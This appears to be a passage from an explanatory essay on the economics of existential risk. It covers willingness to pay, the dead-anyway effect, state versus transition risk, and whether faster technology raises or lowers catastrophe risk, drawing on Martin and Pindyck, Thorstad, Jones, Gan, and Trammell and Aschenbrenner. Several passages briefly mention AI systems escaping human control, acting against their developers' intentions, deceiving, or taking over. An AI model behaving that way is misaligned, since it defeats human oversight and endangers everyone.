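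In this model, each catastrophe still raises society's willingness to pay to avert the other. With Martin and Pindyck's lower-risk inputs and η = 3, society would pay around 10 percent of consumption to avert pandemics, about a third of it because of the threat of economic contractions. It would pay about 23 percent to avert contractions, roughly an eighth of it because of the threat of pandemics.

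The second effect is surprising, since a pandemic leaves fewer people for a recession to harm. It occurs because the model makes the utility of the dead depend on C, the consumption of the living. At η = 2, a living person has a utility of −1/C and a dead person −8/C, so halving consumption lowers a dead person's utility eight times as much as a living person's. Martin and Pindyck justify this dependence by pointing to bequests and other transfers of wealth after death, but extinction would leave nobody to inherit anything.

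This assumption determines whether one risk raises or lowers the value of removing another. In an earlier example from *Death and Destruction in the Economics of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2017), society would pay 12.5 percent of consumption to avert nuclear terrorism, which the paper treats as a purely economic catastrophe. The threat of a deadly virus raises this to 15.3 percent. If the dead instead had a fixed utility that no recession could change, the same inputs would give 11.9 percent, so the virus would lower society's willingness to pay.

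The effect of economic risk on the value of preventing deaths can also reverse. In Martin and Pindyck's model, a death reduces utility more when people are poorer. With Trammell and Aschenbrenner's utility function, which gives death a utility of zero, it reduces utility less, because poorer people have less welfare to lose. At η = 2, the loss is 0.9 units of utility a year for someone with C = 10 and 0.8 for someone with C = 5.

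Martin and Pindyck don't consider two deadly threats together, but their welfare formula extends to this case. With the lower-risk inputs and no economic catastrophes, society would pay 6.3 percent of consumption to avert a pandemic threat if it were the only one, and 5.5 percent to avert one of two identical threats. The amount falls partly because people killed by one pandemic can't be killed by the other, but this effect is small when each pandemic kills only 4 percent of people on average. Most of the drop comes from the model's assumption that a permanent tax on consumption also lowers the utility of the dead.

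Extending the VSL to the death of everyone would be risky, because economists infer it from people's choices about small risks, such as whether to take a more dangerous job for higher pay. Martin and Pindyck calculate that, with a multiple of 7, all American lives would be worth about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of the country's output over the next 40 years. They also cite a study that estimates a VSL of $8.4 million but finds that the same people would pay only $447,000 to avoid certain death.

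### The dead-anyway effect

The amount people would pay for a safeguard does not necessarily reflect how much it improves welfare. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996) show in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth* that someone in great danger may pay more for a given reduction in risk, because they may soon be dead anyway and have no use for the money. Pratt and Zeckhauser call this the dead-anyway effect.

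For a small reduction r in the risk of death, a person's WTP is roughly

r × (utility if alive − utility if dead) / (expected utility of one more dollar).

If money is worthless after death, the expected value of a dollar is its value to a living person times the chance of survival. Someone with a 50 percent chance of dying would therefore pay twice as much to reduce the risk of death by one percentage point as an equally rich person in almost no danger.

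Pratt and Zeckhauser illustrate the effect with Russian roulette. A rational player should pay more to remove one of four bullets from a six-chamber revolver than to remove the only bullet, though people tend to think the opposite. If death has a utility of zero and money is worthless to the dead, removing one of four bullets raises the chance of survival from a third to a half, so the player would give up a third of the utility of staying alive. Removing the only bullet raises the chance from five sixths to one, so the player would give up only a sixth.

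The bullets are alternative causes of death, since only one chamber fires. To make the risks independent, suppose instead that two revolvers each hold one bullet, and someone will fire both at the player. Removing the first bullet raises the chance of survival from 69 to 83 percent, a gain of 14 points, compared with 17 points if there were only one revolver. But the second revolver reduces the usefulness of money by the same proportion as it reduces the benefit of removing the bullet, so the player would give up a sixth of the utility of life in either case.

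Whether this happens with extinction depends on when people pay. If society pays before any catastrophe can strike, everyone is alive to feel the cost, so there is no dead-anyway effect and background risk lowers the WTP. If it pays a little each year, any payments due after extinction cost nothing. In the example with two hazards of 1 percent, society would accept a permanent welfare loss of one third to remove the first and one half to remove the second. Removing the second is still worth more, but only 1.5 times as much, whereas the gain of 50u is about three times the gain of 17u.

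A "high-payment effect" works against the dead-anyway effect, because people who pay a lot become poorer and each further dollar matters more to them. In one of Pratt and Zeckhauser's examples, one person in a population of 100 will die on average. Total WTP for a project that cuts this risk by a tenth is highest when one person bears all the risk, but for a cut of a quarter it is highest when everyone shares the risk.

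Pratt and Zeckhauser argue that governments should correct willingness to pay for the dead-anyway effect. People at high risk would spend freely to reduce it because they don't expect to get much use from their money otherwise, but public money comes from everyone, including people who will probably live to enjoy it. If people of equal wealth had to choose a policy before learning their own risk, they would want the last dollar spent on each group to prevent the same number of deaths.

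This reasoning doesn't carry over neatly to extinction, which threatens every taxpayer at once. *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002) points out that Pratt and Zeckhauser's explanation depends on the absence of markets for annuities and life insurance. These markets move wealth between people who die and people who live, so they could not remove the effect in the case of extinction, which would leave nobody to receive the wealth.

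### High background risk and the "time of perils"

In *High Risk, Low Reward*, summarized by Harris (2023), Thorstad uses background risk to challenge the claim that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth v, the risk of extinction is r in every century, and future value is not discounted. The future is then worth v(1 − r)/r, which is 4v if r is 20 percent and 49v if r is 2 percent.

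Removing all of this century's risk, while leaving later centuries as dangerous as before, gains exactly v. Halving it gains v/2, whether that means removing ten percentage points, from 20 percent to 10, or only one, from 2 percent to 1. Reducing this century's risk by a single point is therefore worth 0.05v if the usual risk per century is 20 percent and 0.5v if it is 2 percent. Someone who thinks humanity is in great and lasting danger should therefore put a lower value on each point of risk removed.

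A permanent reduction in risk is worth more than a temporary one. The commenter titotal, replying to Harris on the EA Forum, considers an AI that halves the risk in every century, from 20 to 10 percent. The value of the future rises from 4v to 9v, a large gain but not an astronomical one.

The result changes if the danger is temporary. On the "time of perils" hypothesis, humanity faces high risk for a short time and very low risk afterwards, for example 20 percent a century and then 0.1 percent a century.

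| Length of the dangerous period | Value of cutting this century's risk by one point |
|---|---|
| 1 century | 10v |
| 10 centuries | 1.4v |
| 50 centuries | 0.05v |
| For ever | 0.05v |

The safeguard is worth 200 times as much if the danger ends this century as it is if the danger never ends. But if the danger lasts for fifty centuries, humanity will almost certainly go extinct before reaching safety, so the safe period adds almost no value.

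Thorstad rejects three reasons to expect such a period. The first is that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad doubts that better coordination or more patient governments would reduce the risk enough. The second is that richer societies will spend more on safety, as in the existential risk Kuznets curve. The third is that people will settle other planets, but this would give little protection against engineered pathogens or misaligned AI.

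Thorstad discusses AI only in a footnote, and several commenters on Harris's summary object to this. Larks thinks AI is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. Jeremy Gillen argues that an AI with the right goals should permanently reduce other existential risks. titotal answers that it might reduce some of them, but that expecting it to bring them all close to zero permanently is wishful thinking. Gerald Monroe adds that AI itself could be a recurring danger if AI systems might escape human control in any century.

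Wei Dai asks what could cause a 10 percent risk in every century for ever. A civilisation that had developed nearly all possible technology could defend itself against every known threat, and new inventions would no longer surprise it. The risk would stay high only if some threat had no practical defence. One possibility is vacuum collapse, a change in the basic state of space that would destroy everything it reached. Wei Dai puts the chance that such a threat exists at perhaps 20 percent.

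None of these replies proves that the danger will end, but doubt about the time of perils is not enough to support Thorstad's conclusion. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the risk falls to 0.1 percent after this century and a 90 percent chance that it stays at 20 percent forever. Cutting this century's risk by one point is then worth 0.1 × 10v + 0.9 × 0.05v, or about 1.05v, which is 21 times its value if the risk is certain to stay at 20 percent. Heavily discounting the distant future makes this difference much smaller.

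### Competing risks in Jones's calculation

Jones (2025) asks in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* what a society should pay for AI safety if it values only people now alive. In Jones's model, AI may kill everyone once, at the end of a period of about ten years. Society can spend money during the period to reduce the risk. It should keep spending until

s/(1 − s) = (effectiveness of spending) × (extinction risk) × (value of remaining life),

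where s is now the share of income it spends. Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk for each 1 percent increase in spending, and the value of remaining life is a multiple of annual consumption. With cautious values of 0.01, 1 percent and 180, the right side is 1.8 percent.

Jones's full baseline gives a much higher figure, with society spending 15.8 percent of its output on AI safety each year for a decade. It assumes that AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. When Jones varies the inputs over wide ranges in 10 million simulations, the best amount averages 8.1 percent. It is zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it.

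The discount factor β, which multiplies the value of life after the dangerous period, accounts for other extinction risks. Jones's August 2025 slides give nuclear war and asteroid impacts as examples. If another catastrophe may kill everyone anyway, surviving AI is worth less, so β should be lower. Jones expects this to make little difference if the other risks are small.

Solving Jones's equation with a lower β supports this. If other catastrophes had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone during the same decade, the best share would fall from 15.8 to 14.7 percent. If that danger continued at the same rate for another three decades, the share would fall to about 13 percent. No dead-anyway effect offsets these reductions, because people pay while they are certainly alive.

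The effect is small partly because Jones's baseline counts only about 30 years of life after the dangerous decade, which leaves other risks little time to accumulate. When Jones gives some weight to future generations, the best share rises to 29.5 percent. This extra value depends more heavily on humanity surviving the other risks as the time horizon grows.

### When other risks make AI safety worth more or less

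AI can change these other risks, and so change the value of making AI safe. Suppose AI poses a one-off 5 percent risk of extinction at the start. Removing this risk is worth 5 percent of the value of the future that would follow, or 0.05u/(ρ + b), where b is the hazard from everything else. The table compares a world in which b stays at 0.1 percent a year with worlds in which AI raises it to 0.2 percent or lowers it to 0.04 percent.

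| Time preference ρ (% a year) | AI raises other hazards to 0.2% | Other hazards stay at 0.1% | AI lowers other hazards to 0.04% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3u | 2.4u | 2.5u |
| 0.1 | 16.7u | 25u | 35.7u |
| 0 | 25u | 50u | 125u |

If AI protects humanity from pandemics and nuclear war, making AI safe is worth more, because the people this saves can expect a longer future. If AI helps more groups build biological weapons, preventing an AI takeover is worth less. Neither change matters much to a planner who discounts the future at 2 percent a year, but for one who doesn't discount it at all, AI safety is worth five times as much in the last column of the table as in the first.

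Extinction risk from AI also lowers the value of reducing other risks. With ρ at 0.1 percent, lowering the other hazards from 0.1 to 0.04 percent a year adds 214u to the value of the future if AI is safe. The expected gain falls to 204u if AI has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone first, and to 107u if that chance is 50 percent. A vaccine programme that protects humanity for centuries is therefore worth twice as much if AI is safe as it is if AI has a 50 percent chance of causing extinction first.

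## State risk, transition risk and the effect of speed on each

The last example combined a one-time 5 percent risk from AI with a hazard from everything else that continued every year. If faster progress brings a safer world ten years sooner, it spares humanity ten years of the continuing hazard, but it doesn't remove a danger that humanity has to pass through in any case. Whether slowing technology down would make humanity safer therefore depends partly on how much of the total risk is of each kind.

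### Two kinds of risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which accrue for as long as the world stays in a certain condition, from step risks, which come from moving to a new condition. Ord, among others, calls the second kind transition risks. People who live below a cracked dam face a state risk, and staying for two years is about twice as dangerous as staying for one. A patient who needs an operation faces a transition risk. The anaesthetic is about as dangerous next year as this year, and a surgeon who works twice as fast does not halve the danger.

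One way to tell state risks from transition risks is to imagine that technological progress stops tomorrow, while everything already in use stays in use. State risks would continue, and transition risks would disappear.

Nuclear arsenals are a state risk by this test, because a war could break out in any year in which they exist. Building them also involved a transition risk. Before the first nuclear test, in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If that danger had been real, it would have come with the first test, not with each year since. A step that is harmless in itself can also greatly increase existential risk by leading to a more dangerous state.

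Pathogen engineering is harder to classify. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat a widespread ability to engineer pathogens as a feature of the state of technology, alongside abilities that offset it, such as detecting new diseases and developing vaccines. But in slides from January 2025, they also give a frontier virology laboratory as an example of transition risk. Both descriptions can be right about the same research. A new virus might escape the week the laboratory makes it, and if the scientists publish their method, the method remains available permanently. The spread of the method fits neither definition well. If research stopped tomorrow, more people would still learn the existing techniques and buy the equipment, so the hazard would keep rising without any new discoveries. We could count this spread as technological progress, but then progress would continue after research stopped.

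AI carries both kinds of risk. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, treats training a stronger model as a transition risk, because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. Gan models this risk as depending on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes. Keeping a model in use is a state risk. Each month, Gan explains, is another chance for people to misuse the model and for the model to act against its developers' intentions. A pause in development therefore stops only the transition risk, unless developers also withdraw the models already in use.

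Some of the danger from a model in use behaves like a transition risk. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has a hidden fault, and that a faulty model causes a catastrophe at a hazard of 0.5 a month. Almost all of the 10 percent risk then falls in the first year. If there has been no catastrophe by then, the model is almost certainly sound, and using it for a second year adds only about 0.03 percent. The risk from misuse doesn't fade this way, because new people can try it every month, and neither does the risk from a fault that appears only in rare circumstances.

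In the main scenario, Gan assumes that half of the risk on the full-speed path is state risk and half is transition risk.

### Adding up risk by level of technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with pure state risk and no policy response. They let A stand for the overall level of technology and assume that the hazard rate h depends only on A. The usual way to find the cumulative risk X is to add up the hazard over time, but we can also add it up over levels of technology. If technology advances by v units a year, the world spends 1/v years on each unit, so

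X = ∫ h(A) × (1/v) dA.

Speed appears only in the factor 1/v, so moving faster through any range of technology levels reduces the risk from that range, even if those levels are much more dangerous than today's.

Suppose the world faces fifty years at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, then fifty years at 0.3 percent, and then permanent safety. Cumulative risk is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20, and the chance of survival is 82 percent. If technology advanced twice as fast, each period would last 25 years, cumulative risk would be 0.10, and the chance of survival would be 90 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that Bostrom and Ord had both made this point informally.

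People living through an acceleration might well think that it had made things worse. Suppose the world in this example skips ten years in which the annual risk is 0.1 percent. Cumulative risk over all time falls from 0.20 to 0.19, but risk over the next fifty years rises from 0.05 to 0.07 because the more dangerous period begins sooner. Someone who cares only about the coming decades would then have a reason to slow technology down, while someone who cares about humanity's long-term survival would have a reason to speed it up. Many people concerned about the long term have assumed the opposite.

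A leap forward avoids only the risk of the years it skips. At 0.1 percent a year, ten years carry a total risk of about one percentage point. If skipping those years required taking an extra 2 percent risk with AI, the world would be better off waiting.

A burst of progress followed by a stall can also increase risk. Suppose a race between companies brings the 0.3 percent period forward by five years, and progress then stalls until the original schedule catches up. The world spends those five years at an annual risk of 0.3 percent instead of 0.1 percent, so cumulative risk rises by about one percentage point. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result applies only if the world passes through the same levels in less time, without staying longer at any of them.

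It also applies only if technology eventually becomes safe enough for cumulative risk to be finite. If it doesn't, humanity has no chance of surviving forever, and a temporary acceleration can change only how long humanity lasts. For example, if the hazard is 0.1 percent a year for the next fifty years and 1 percent a year after that, the expected time until catastrophe is about 144 years. It would be 100 years if the more dangerous technology arrived immediately, and 1,000 years if progress stopped today.

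A permanent acceleration can make lasting survival possible where it was not before. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 percent a year divided by the level of technology, A, which is now 1. If technology grows by 2 percent a year, the hazard falls exponentially and the cumulative hazard, X, is 0.001/0.02 = 0.05. Humanity then has a 95 percent chance of never suffering a catastrophe. If technology instead grows by a fixed 0.02 units a year, it starts at the same speed, but the hazard falls too slowly for X to stay finite. The chance of lasting survival is then zero, although humanity would still have a 61 percent chance of surviving for a million years.

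### Why standing still is fatal under state risk

Under pure state risk, if technology stops advancing for good, the hazard stays constant and an eventual catastrophe is certain, even if further progress would have led to safety. Going back to an earlier, safer level of technology would not help for long. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again. If this happened often enough, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

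A catastrophe that is certain to happen eventually may still be far off. At a constant hazard of 0.001 percent a year, the expected wait is a hundred thousand years. The hazard also need not stay constant if technology halts, since countries could dismantle their nuclear warheads without inventing anything. The conclusion that catastrophe is certain depends on the assumption that technology alone determines the hazard, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner drop when they add policy to the model.

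Under pure transition risk, all the danger comes from taking new steps, so the safest course is to stop, which immediately reduces the hazard to zero. Many people who favour halting technology, and many who oppose it, may disagree mainly about whether the actual risk is closer to pure state risk or pure transition risk.

### When progress itself is the danger

To model transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on speed as well as on the level of technology:

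h = f(A) × v^ζ.

The function f(A) allows some technologies to be more dangerous to develop than others, and the exponent ζ (zeta) determines how strongly the hazard responds to speed. Since the world spends 1/v years on each unit of progress, the risk per unit is

f(A) × v^(ζ−1).

Faster progress therefore lowers cumulative risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1. The table shows the effect of doubling the speed.

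| ζ | Hazard per year | Years spent on each unit of progress | Risk per unit of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure state risk) | unchanged | × 0.5 | × 0.5 |
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.5 | × 0.71 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 0.5 | unchanged |
| 1.5 | × 2.83 | × 0.5 | × 1.41 |
| 2 | × 4 | × 0.5 | × 2 |

The direction of the effect doesn't depend on f(A), so it holds whether later technologies are more or less dangerous than earlier ones. But f(A) matters for explaining any past rise in the hazard. Technology has grown at a roughly constant rate for a long time, so if all risk were transition risk, the hazard could have risen only if each new advance was more dangerous than the one before.

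An exponent of 1 describes a series of independent experiments, each with its own chance of disaster. Jones used this assumption in a 2016 economic model, comparing technological development to Russian roulette. In the version that Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe, every proportional increase in technology carries the same hazard. Suppose each doubling adds 0.01 to cumulative risk. Ten doublings then carry a 9.5 percent risk of catastrophe, whether they take about 350 years at 2 percent annual growth or about 175 years at 4 percent.

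If the doublings continued forever, catastrophe would be certain at any speed. Humanity can survive in this model only by stopping at some point, and Jones finds that stopping is best if risk aversion is high enough. Humanity's chance of survival then depends on where it stops but not on how fast it gets there.

Bostrom's urn analogy leads to much the same conclusion. Inventing technologies is like drawing balls from an urn, and one of the balls may destroy the civilisation that draws it. Drawing faster brings that ball out sooner, but the chance that it is among the first hundred balls is the same at any speed. However, the analogy describes pure transition risk only if the ball does its damage at once. If the ball is an easy way to make a deadly virus, and nobody uses it for decades, drawing it has put the world into a more dangerous state, and humanity's chance of survival depends on how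 quickly it draws a ball that provides a defence.

An exponent above 1 means that experiments are more dangerous when run at the same time than when run one after another. This seems plausible for AI. If companies released new models twice as often, the same number of safety researchers would have to test twice as many models and would have less time to learn from each one before the next came out.

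A mixture of state risk and independent experiments behaves like an exponent between 0 and 1. If each accounts for half of the hazard, doubling the speed raises the yearly hazard by half but lowers the risk per unit of progress by a quarter. Gan's full-speed scenario has this mixture, with a cumulative risk of 1.39 and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If speed did not change how much developers knew about safety at each level of capability, going twice as fast would reduce that chance to 65 percent, and going half as fast would raise it to 87.5 percent. Infinite speed would still leave a 50 percent chance, because it would remove only the state risk.

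Nobody has measured ζ for existential risk, and it's hard to see how anyone could do so directly. Records of smaller accidents might help. For example, if laboratories with rapidly growing workloads had more accidents per experiment, this would suggest an exponent above 1. But accidents of that size may be a poor guide to extinction risk.

### The safest speed

Now suppose the world faces a state risk and a transition risk with an exponent of 2. Let r be the speed of progress, where 1 is today's speed, and let one unit of progress be what the world achieves in a year at that speed. The state hazard is s a year and the transition hazard is c·r² a year. Dividing both by r gives the risk per unit of progress:

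s/r + c·r.

Moving slowly makes the first term large, because the world is exposed to the state risk for longer. Moving fast makes the second term large. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, at

r = √(s/c).

The table uses invented values of 0.001 for s and 0.004 for c, and assumes that the world becomes permanently safe after 100 units of progress.

| Speed r | Years to reach safety | State risk per unit | Transition risk per unit | Total per unit | Chance of reaching safety (%) |
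|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0004 | 0.0104 | 35 |
| 0.25 | 400 | 0.0040 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 | 61 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0040 | 67 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.0010 | 0.0040 | 0.0050 | 61 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.0005 | 0.0080 | 0.0085 | 43 |

The safest speed is half of today's. Slowing to a quarter of today's speed is exactly as dangerous as continuing at today's speed, but most of the risk then comes from waiting instead of hurrying.

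In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner look for this risk-minimising rate of technological growth. They find it is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth improves both consumption and the chance of survival. The case for a high rate rests partly on the idea that richer societies spend more on safety, an effect that the simple formula above leaves out.

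A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, an essay for business readers, describes the trade-off without that effect. If the hazard is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation (here, an exponent above 1), the safest rate can be finite. But with even a little state risk, the safest rate is above zero, because as r approaches zero, s/r grows without limit however small s is, while c·r goes to zero.

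A safest speed above zero may still be well below today's speed, as it is in the table, so 2PM's conclusion that slower progress is safer only under extremely narrow conditions does not follow. The result counts against stopping permanently, but it leaves open whether the world should speed up or slow down.

The answer is very sensitive to the exponent. For any ζ above 1, the safest speed is

r = [s / ((ζ − 1)c)]^(1/ζ).

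With the same s and c, this gives an optimal speed of 0.63 times today's if ζ is 1.5 and 2.3 times today's if ζ is 1.1. Today's speed is optimal if ζ is 1.25. Two people could therefore agree on how dangerous the world is today, and on how much of the danger comes from new technology, but disagree about whether progress is too fast or too slow because they differ slightly on how much riskier experiments become when they happen closer together.

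The state hazard, s, has a weaker effect on the safest speed. With an exponent of 2, that speed rises only with the square root of s, so a world with four times the state hazard should move twice as fast. AI might change s in either direction. If it protected humanity so well against pandemics and nuclear war that s fell by three quarters, waiting would be less dangerous, and the safest speed for later technology would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. If the AI systems in use were themselves a large and lasting hazard, s and the safest speed would both rise.

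Adding a transition risk with an exponent of 1 wouldn't change the safest speed. Suppose one of the 100 steps is building superintelligent AI, which carries a 20 percent risk at any speed. The chance of reaching safety falls by a fifth in every row of the table, so half of today's speed is still the safest. The size of a one-off risk can be a reason not to take the step, but doesn't by itself justify approaching it slowly.

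Whether to take the step at all depends on the time horizon. Without the extra 20 percent risk, moving at half of today's speed brings a cumulative risk of 0.4 over 200 years, followed by safety. Stopping now brings a cumulative risk of 0.2 over those 200 years and doesn't reach 0.4 until 400 years have passed. In this example, a permanent halt is the safest choice for the first four centuries but the worst in the very long run. If there were no safe world to reach, moving would add risk with no later safety to offset it.

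### When time makes the next step safer

So far, this section has treated the risk at each level of technology as depending on speed but not on how long people have had to prepare. Preparation time matters to Bostrom's view of AI. *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, reports that he considers rapid progress in computer hardware broadly undesirable, because the state risks of a world without superintelligent AI seem low compared with the step risk of building it. If the step were equally dangerous at any date, delay would add little risk but would not be useful. The argument therefore also needs the premise that people can use the extra time to make the step safer.

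The same discussion reports a reply by Kenzi Amodei based on the Great Filter, the idea that some obstacle prevents almost all life from spreading visibly through space. An AI that destroyed its makers might well spread through space itself, so an AI takeover would be a poor explanation for why we see nobody out there. If the obstacle still lies ahead of humanity, it is more likely to be some other danger, and the state risks may be higher than Bostrom thinks. But this is weak evidence, because the obstacle may lie in the past. For example, life may be extremely unlikely to begin.

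*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) is an economic study of how fast society should scale up a technology that may prove harmful. In its model, a bad technology may turn into a good one over time, as governments write laws and build institutions and scientists develop remedies such as vaccines or safer AI. This may be less likely once the technology is in wide use, because large-scale harms are harder to repair. In that case, going slowly gives society more time both to find out whether the technology is harmful and to fix it before the harm becomes large.

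Gan's two papers include this effect in a model of AI development. Safety research builds up knowledge month by month, which reduces every later hazard from training or using models. Slower development therefore adds state risk, because each model stays in use longer before the next one arrives, but it also gives researchers more time before they face each new level of capability.

In the main case of the second paper, the benefit of more time for research outweighs the risk from longer exposure. Gan compares two ways to find computing power for safety research. A company can take it from serving customers, which leaves the pace of development unchanged, or from its work on stronger models, which slows development. Both provide the same amount of extra safety research, but taking the computing power from development reduces cumulative risk by 25 percent more, entirely because of the slower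 pace.

The effect of a pause also depends on when in development it happens. At the start of Gan's scenario, the model in use has a state hazard of about 0.0024 a month. A one-year pause then adds 0.018 to cumulative risk, but the safety knowledge gained during the year cuts all later hazards by 64 percent, so the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 40 percent. At the end of the full-speed path, the state hazard is about 0.6 a month, so a one-month pause just before the final level would carry a risk of about 45 percent.

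Gan chose a value for the productivity of safety research that would produce the fall from 75 to 40 percent, so the fall is not evidence that a pause would work. Both figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 40 percent was the group's estimate for a system of regulation, which Gan interpreted as a year's pause. If researchers learned nothing during that year, the pause would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 76 percent.

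## How wealth, policy and uneven progress change the effect of speed

Technological progress also makes societies richer, and a richer society can afford to give up more consumption for safety. When Trammell and Aschenbrenner add this choice to their model, it can produce what they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, on which the hazard first rises with technology and then falls. The name comes from the environmental Kuznets curve, the idea that pollution grows as a country industrialises and shrinks once people are rich enough to pay for clean air.

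### A planner who trades consumption for safety

In the model, A is both the level of technology and the most that society could consume. A single planner chooses x, the share of this potential consumption that society actually enjoys. Consumption and the hazard are then

C = A·x and h = h̄·A^α·x^β,

where h̄ is a constant. Lowering x can mean banning a risky production method or paying for something like pandemic detection. The exponent α measures how much danger technology adds if x stays the same, and β measures how strongly restraint reduces it.

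Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α. In their simulation α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard if x does not change. But if society keeps its old level of consumption and spends the whole gain on safety, x halves and so does the hazard (2 × ¼ = ½). If β were not greater than α, the hazard could fall only if consumption fell, and humanity could survive only by shrinking its consumption towards zero.

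The planner compares the cost of a little more safety with its benefit. Giving up 1 percent of consumption costs society 1 percent of C^(1−η) in utility and lowers the hazard by β percent. If V is the expected discounted value of the future, the cost and the benefit are equal when

C^(1−η) = β·h·V.

At first the left side is larger, so the planner gives up nothing and the hazard rises with technology. As society gets richer, consumption matters less at the margin, and both the hazard and the value of the future increase. Once the two sides meet, the planner starts paying for safety, and from then on the hazard is

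h = C^(1−η) / (β·V).

### Why lasting survival requires η above 1

If η is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so V cannot exceed 1/(ρ(η−1)). With Trammell and Aschenbrenner's values of 2 percent for ρ and 1.5 for η, that limit is 100. Consumption keeps growing exponentially, so C^(1−η) and the hazard eventually fall exponentially. Cumulative risk is then finite, and humanity has some chance of surviving forever.

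If η is below 1, the value of the future grows as fast as C^(1−η), and the hazard settles at a constant level above zero. If η is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for cumulative risk to stay finite. Catastrophe is certain in both cases, even under the policy the planner considers best.

This condition does not depend on the planner's patience. Even a planner who discounts the future heavily will eventually make the world safe enough if η is above 1, although humanity is less likely to survive until then.

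When η is below 1, growth can shorten humanity's expected future. At η = 0.5, with the simulation's other values, the hazard settles at 0.5 percent a year, so the expected time until catastrophe is 200 years. Stopping technology at today's level would keep the hazard at about 0.1 percent a year, for an expected time of about a thousand years.

Growth must also be fast enough. If technology grew only in proportion to t^k, lasting survival would require

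k > (β + η − 1) / ((β − α)(η − 1)),

which is 5 with the simulation's values. Technology that grew with the fourth power of time would not make society rich quickly enough.

### The simulated path

The simulation begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and technology grows by 2 percent a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner choose the constants so that the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today, a figure they take from the economist Nicholas Stern. The hazard peaks around 2050 at about 0.18 percent. In the simulation, humanity has about a 65 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe from today onward.

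Most of the remaining danger comes after the peak. A 65 percent chance of survival means a cumulative hazard of 0.43, of which only about 0.035 comes before 2050. The hazard then declines slowly, eventually by 0.4 percent a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve and the time of perils lasts for centuries. By 2150 the planner is giving up about 70 percent of potential consumption, yet the hazard is still about 0.11 percent a year.

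If technology suddenly leaps ten years ahead, to 1.22 times its current level, humanity skips ten years of risk at a little over 0.1 percent a year. This removes 0.011 from cumulative risk and raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Policy doesn't change this direct gain, because the planner would not yet be spending on safety during those years. The later policy response makes the world safe enough for the gain to last.

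An acceleration that people expect can also help by making the future more valuable. A planner who is already spending on safety will then spend more before the extra wealth arrives.

The 65 percent figure is illustrative, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some inputs partly to make the curve easy to see. The simulated planner also spends nothing on safety until the hazard peaks, which they acknowledge is unappealing. A different hazard function could make safety spending worthwhile while the hazard is still rising, without changing the long-run result.

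### How policy changes transition risk

Policy can also change how speed affects transition risk. Without it, faster progress raises cumulative risk if ζ, the exponent that links the hazard to the speed of progress, is above 1. Once the planner is paying for safety, a brief acceleration raises cumulative risk only if ζ is above

1 + β/(η − 1),

or 5 with the simulation's values of β and η.

For example, suppose ζ is 2 and the speed of progress doubles. With no change in policy, the hazard quadruples and the risk per unit of progress doubles. But the planner cuts consumption by about 43 percent while the acceleration lasts, so the hazard rises to 1.3 times its old level. Because the world spends half as long on each unit of progress, the risk per unit falls by about a third.

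This result depends on safety efforts that protect against several dangers at once. Suppose two risky experiments each take a year, and halving the risk of either requires society to halve its consumption for that year. Halving both risks takes two years of reduced consumption if the experiments happen one after the other, but only one year if they happen together. Doing them faster therefore reduces the consumption society must give up for the same safety.

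Some safety measures protect against every biological experiment under way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases. But each laboratory needs its own safety equipment, so twice as many laboratories need twice as much. AI safety probably involves both kinds of measure. Every developer could use a published method for detecting deception in AI models, but somebody would still have to test each new model.

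Even if all safety effort were shared, the threshold would stay at 1 until the planner began to pay for safety, when the higher threshold would apply. In the simulation this happens around 2050, so policy would not yet have widened the conditions under which an acceleration today lowers transition risk.

### When safety follows the calendar

The case for speed also assumes that everything affecting the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves only with calendar time:

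h = A·(1 + t)^(−2).

More advanced technology always makes this world more dangerous, while other changes, such as better institutions, gradually make it safer. If the level of technology, A, grows as (1 + t)^k, cumulative risk is 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1 and infinite when k is 1 or more.

| Growth of technology | Cumulative risk | Chance of lasting survival (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (k = 0) | 1 | 37 |
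| k = 0.5 | 2 | 14 |
| k = 0.9 | 10 | 0.005 |
| k = 1.5 | Infinite | 0 |

Accelerating from k = 0.5 to k = 1.5 makes catastrophe certain. People might not notice the mistake, because the hazard falls every year in both cases. Stopping technological progress is the safest choice here, but it leads to catastrophe in the model where technology alone determines the hazard.

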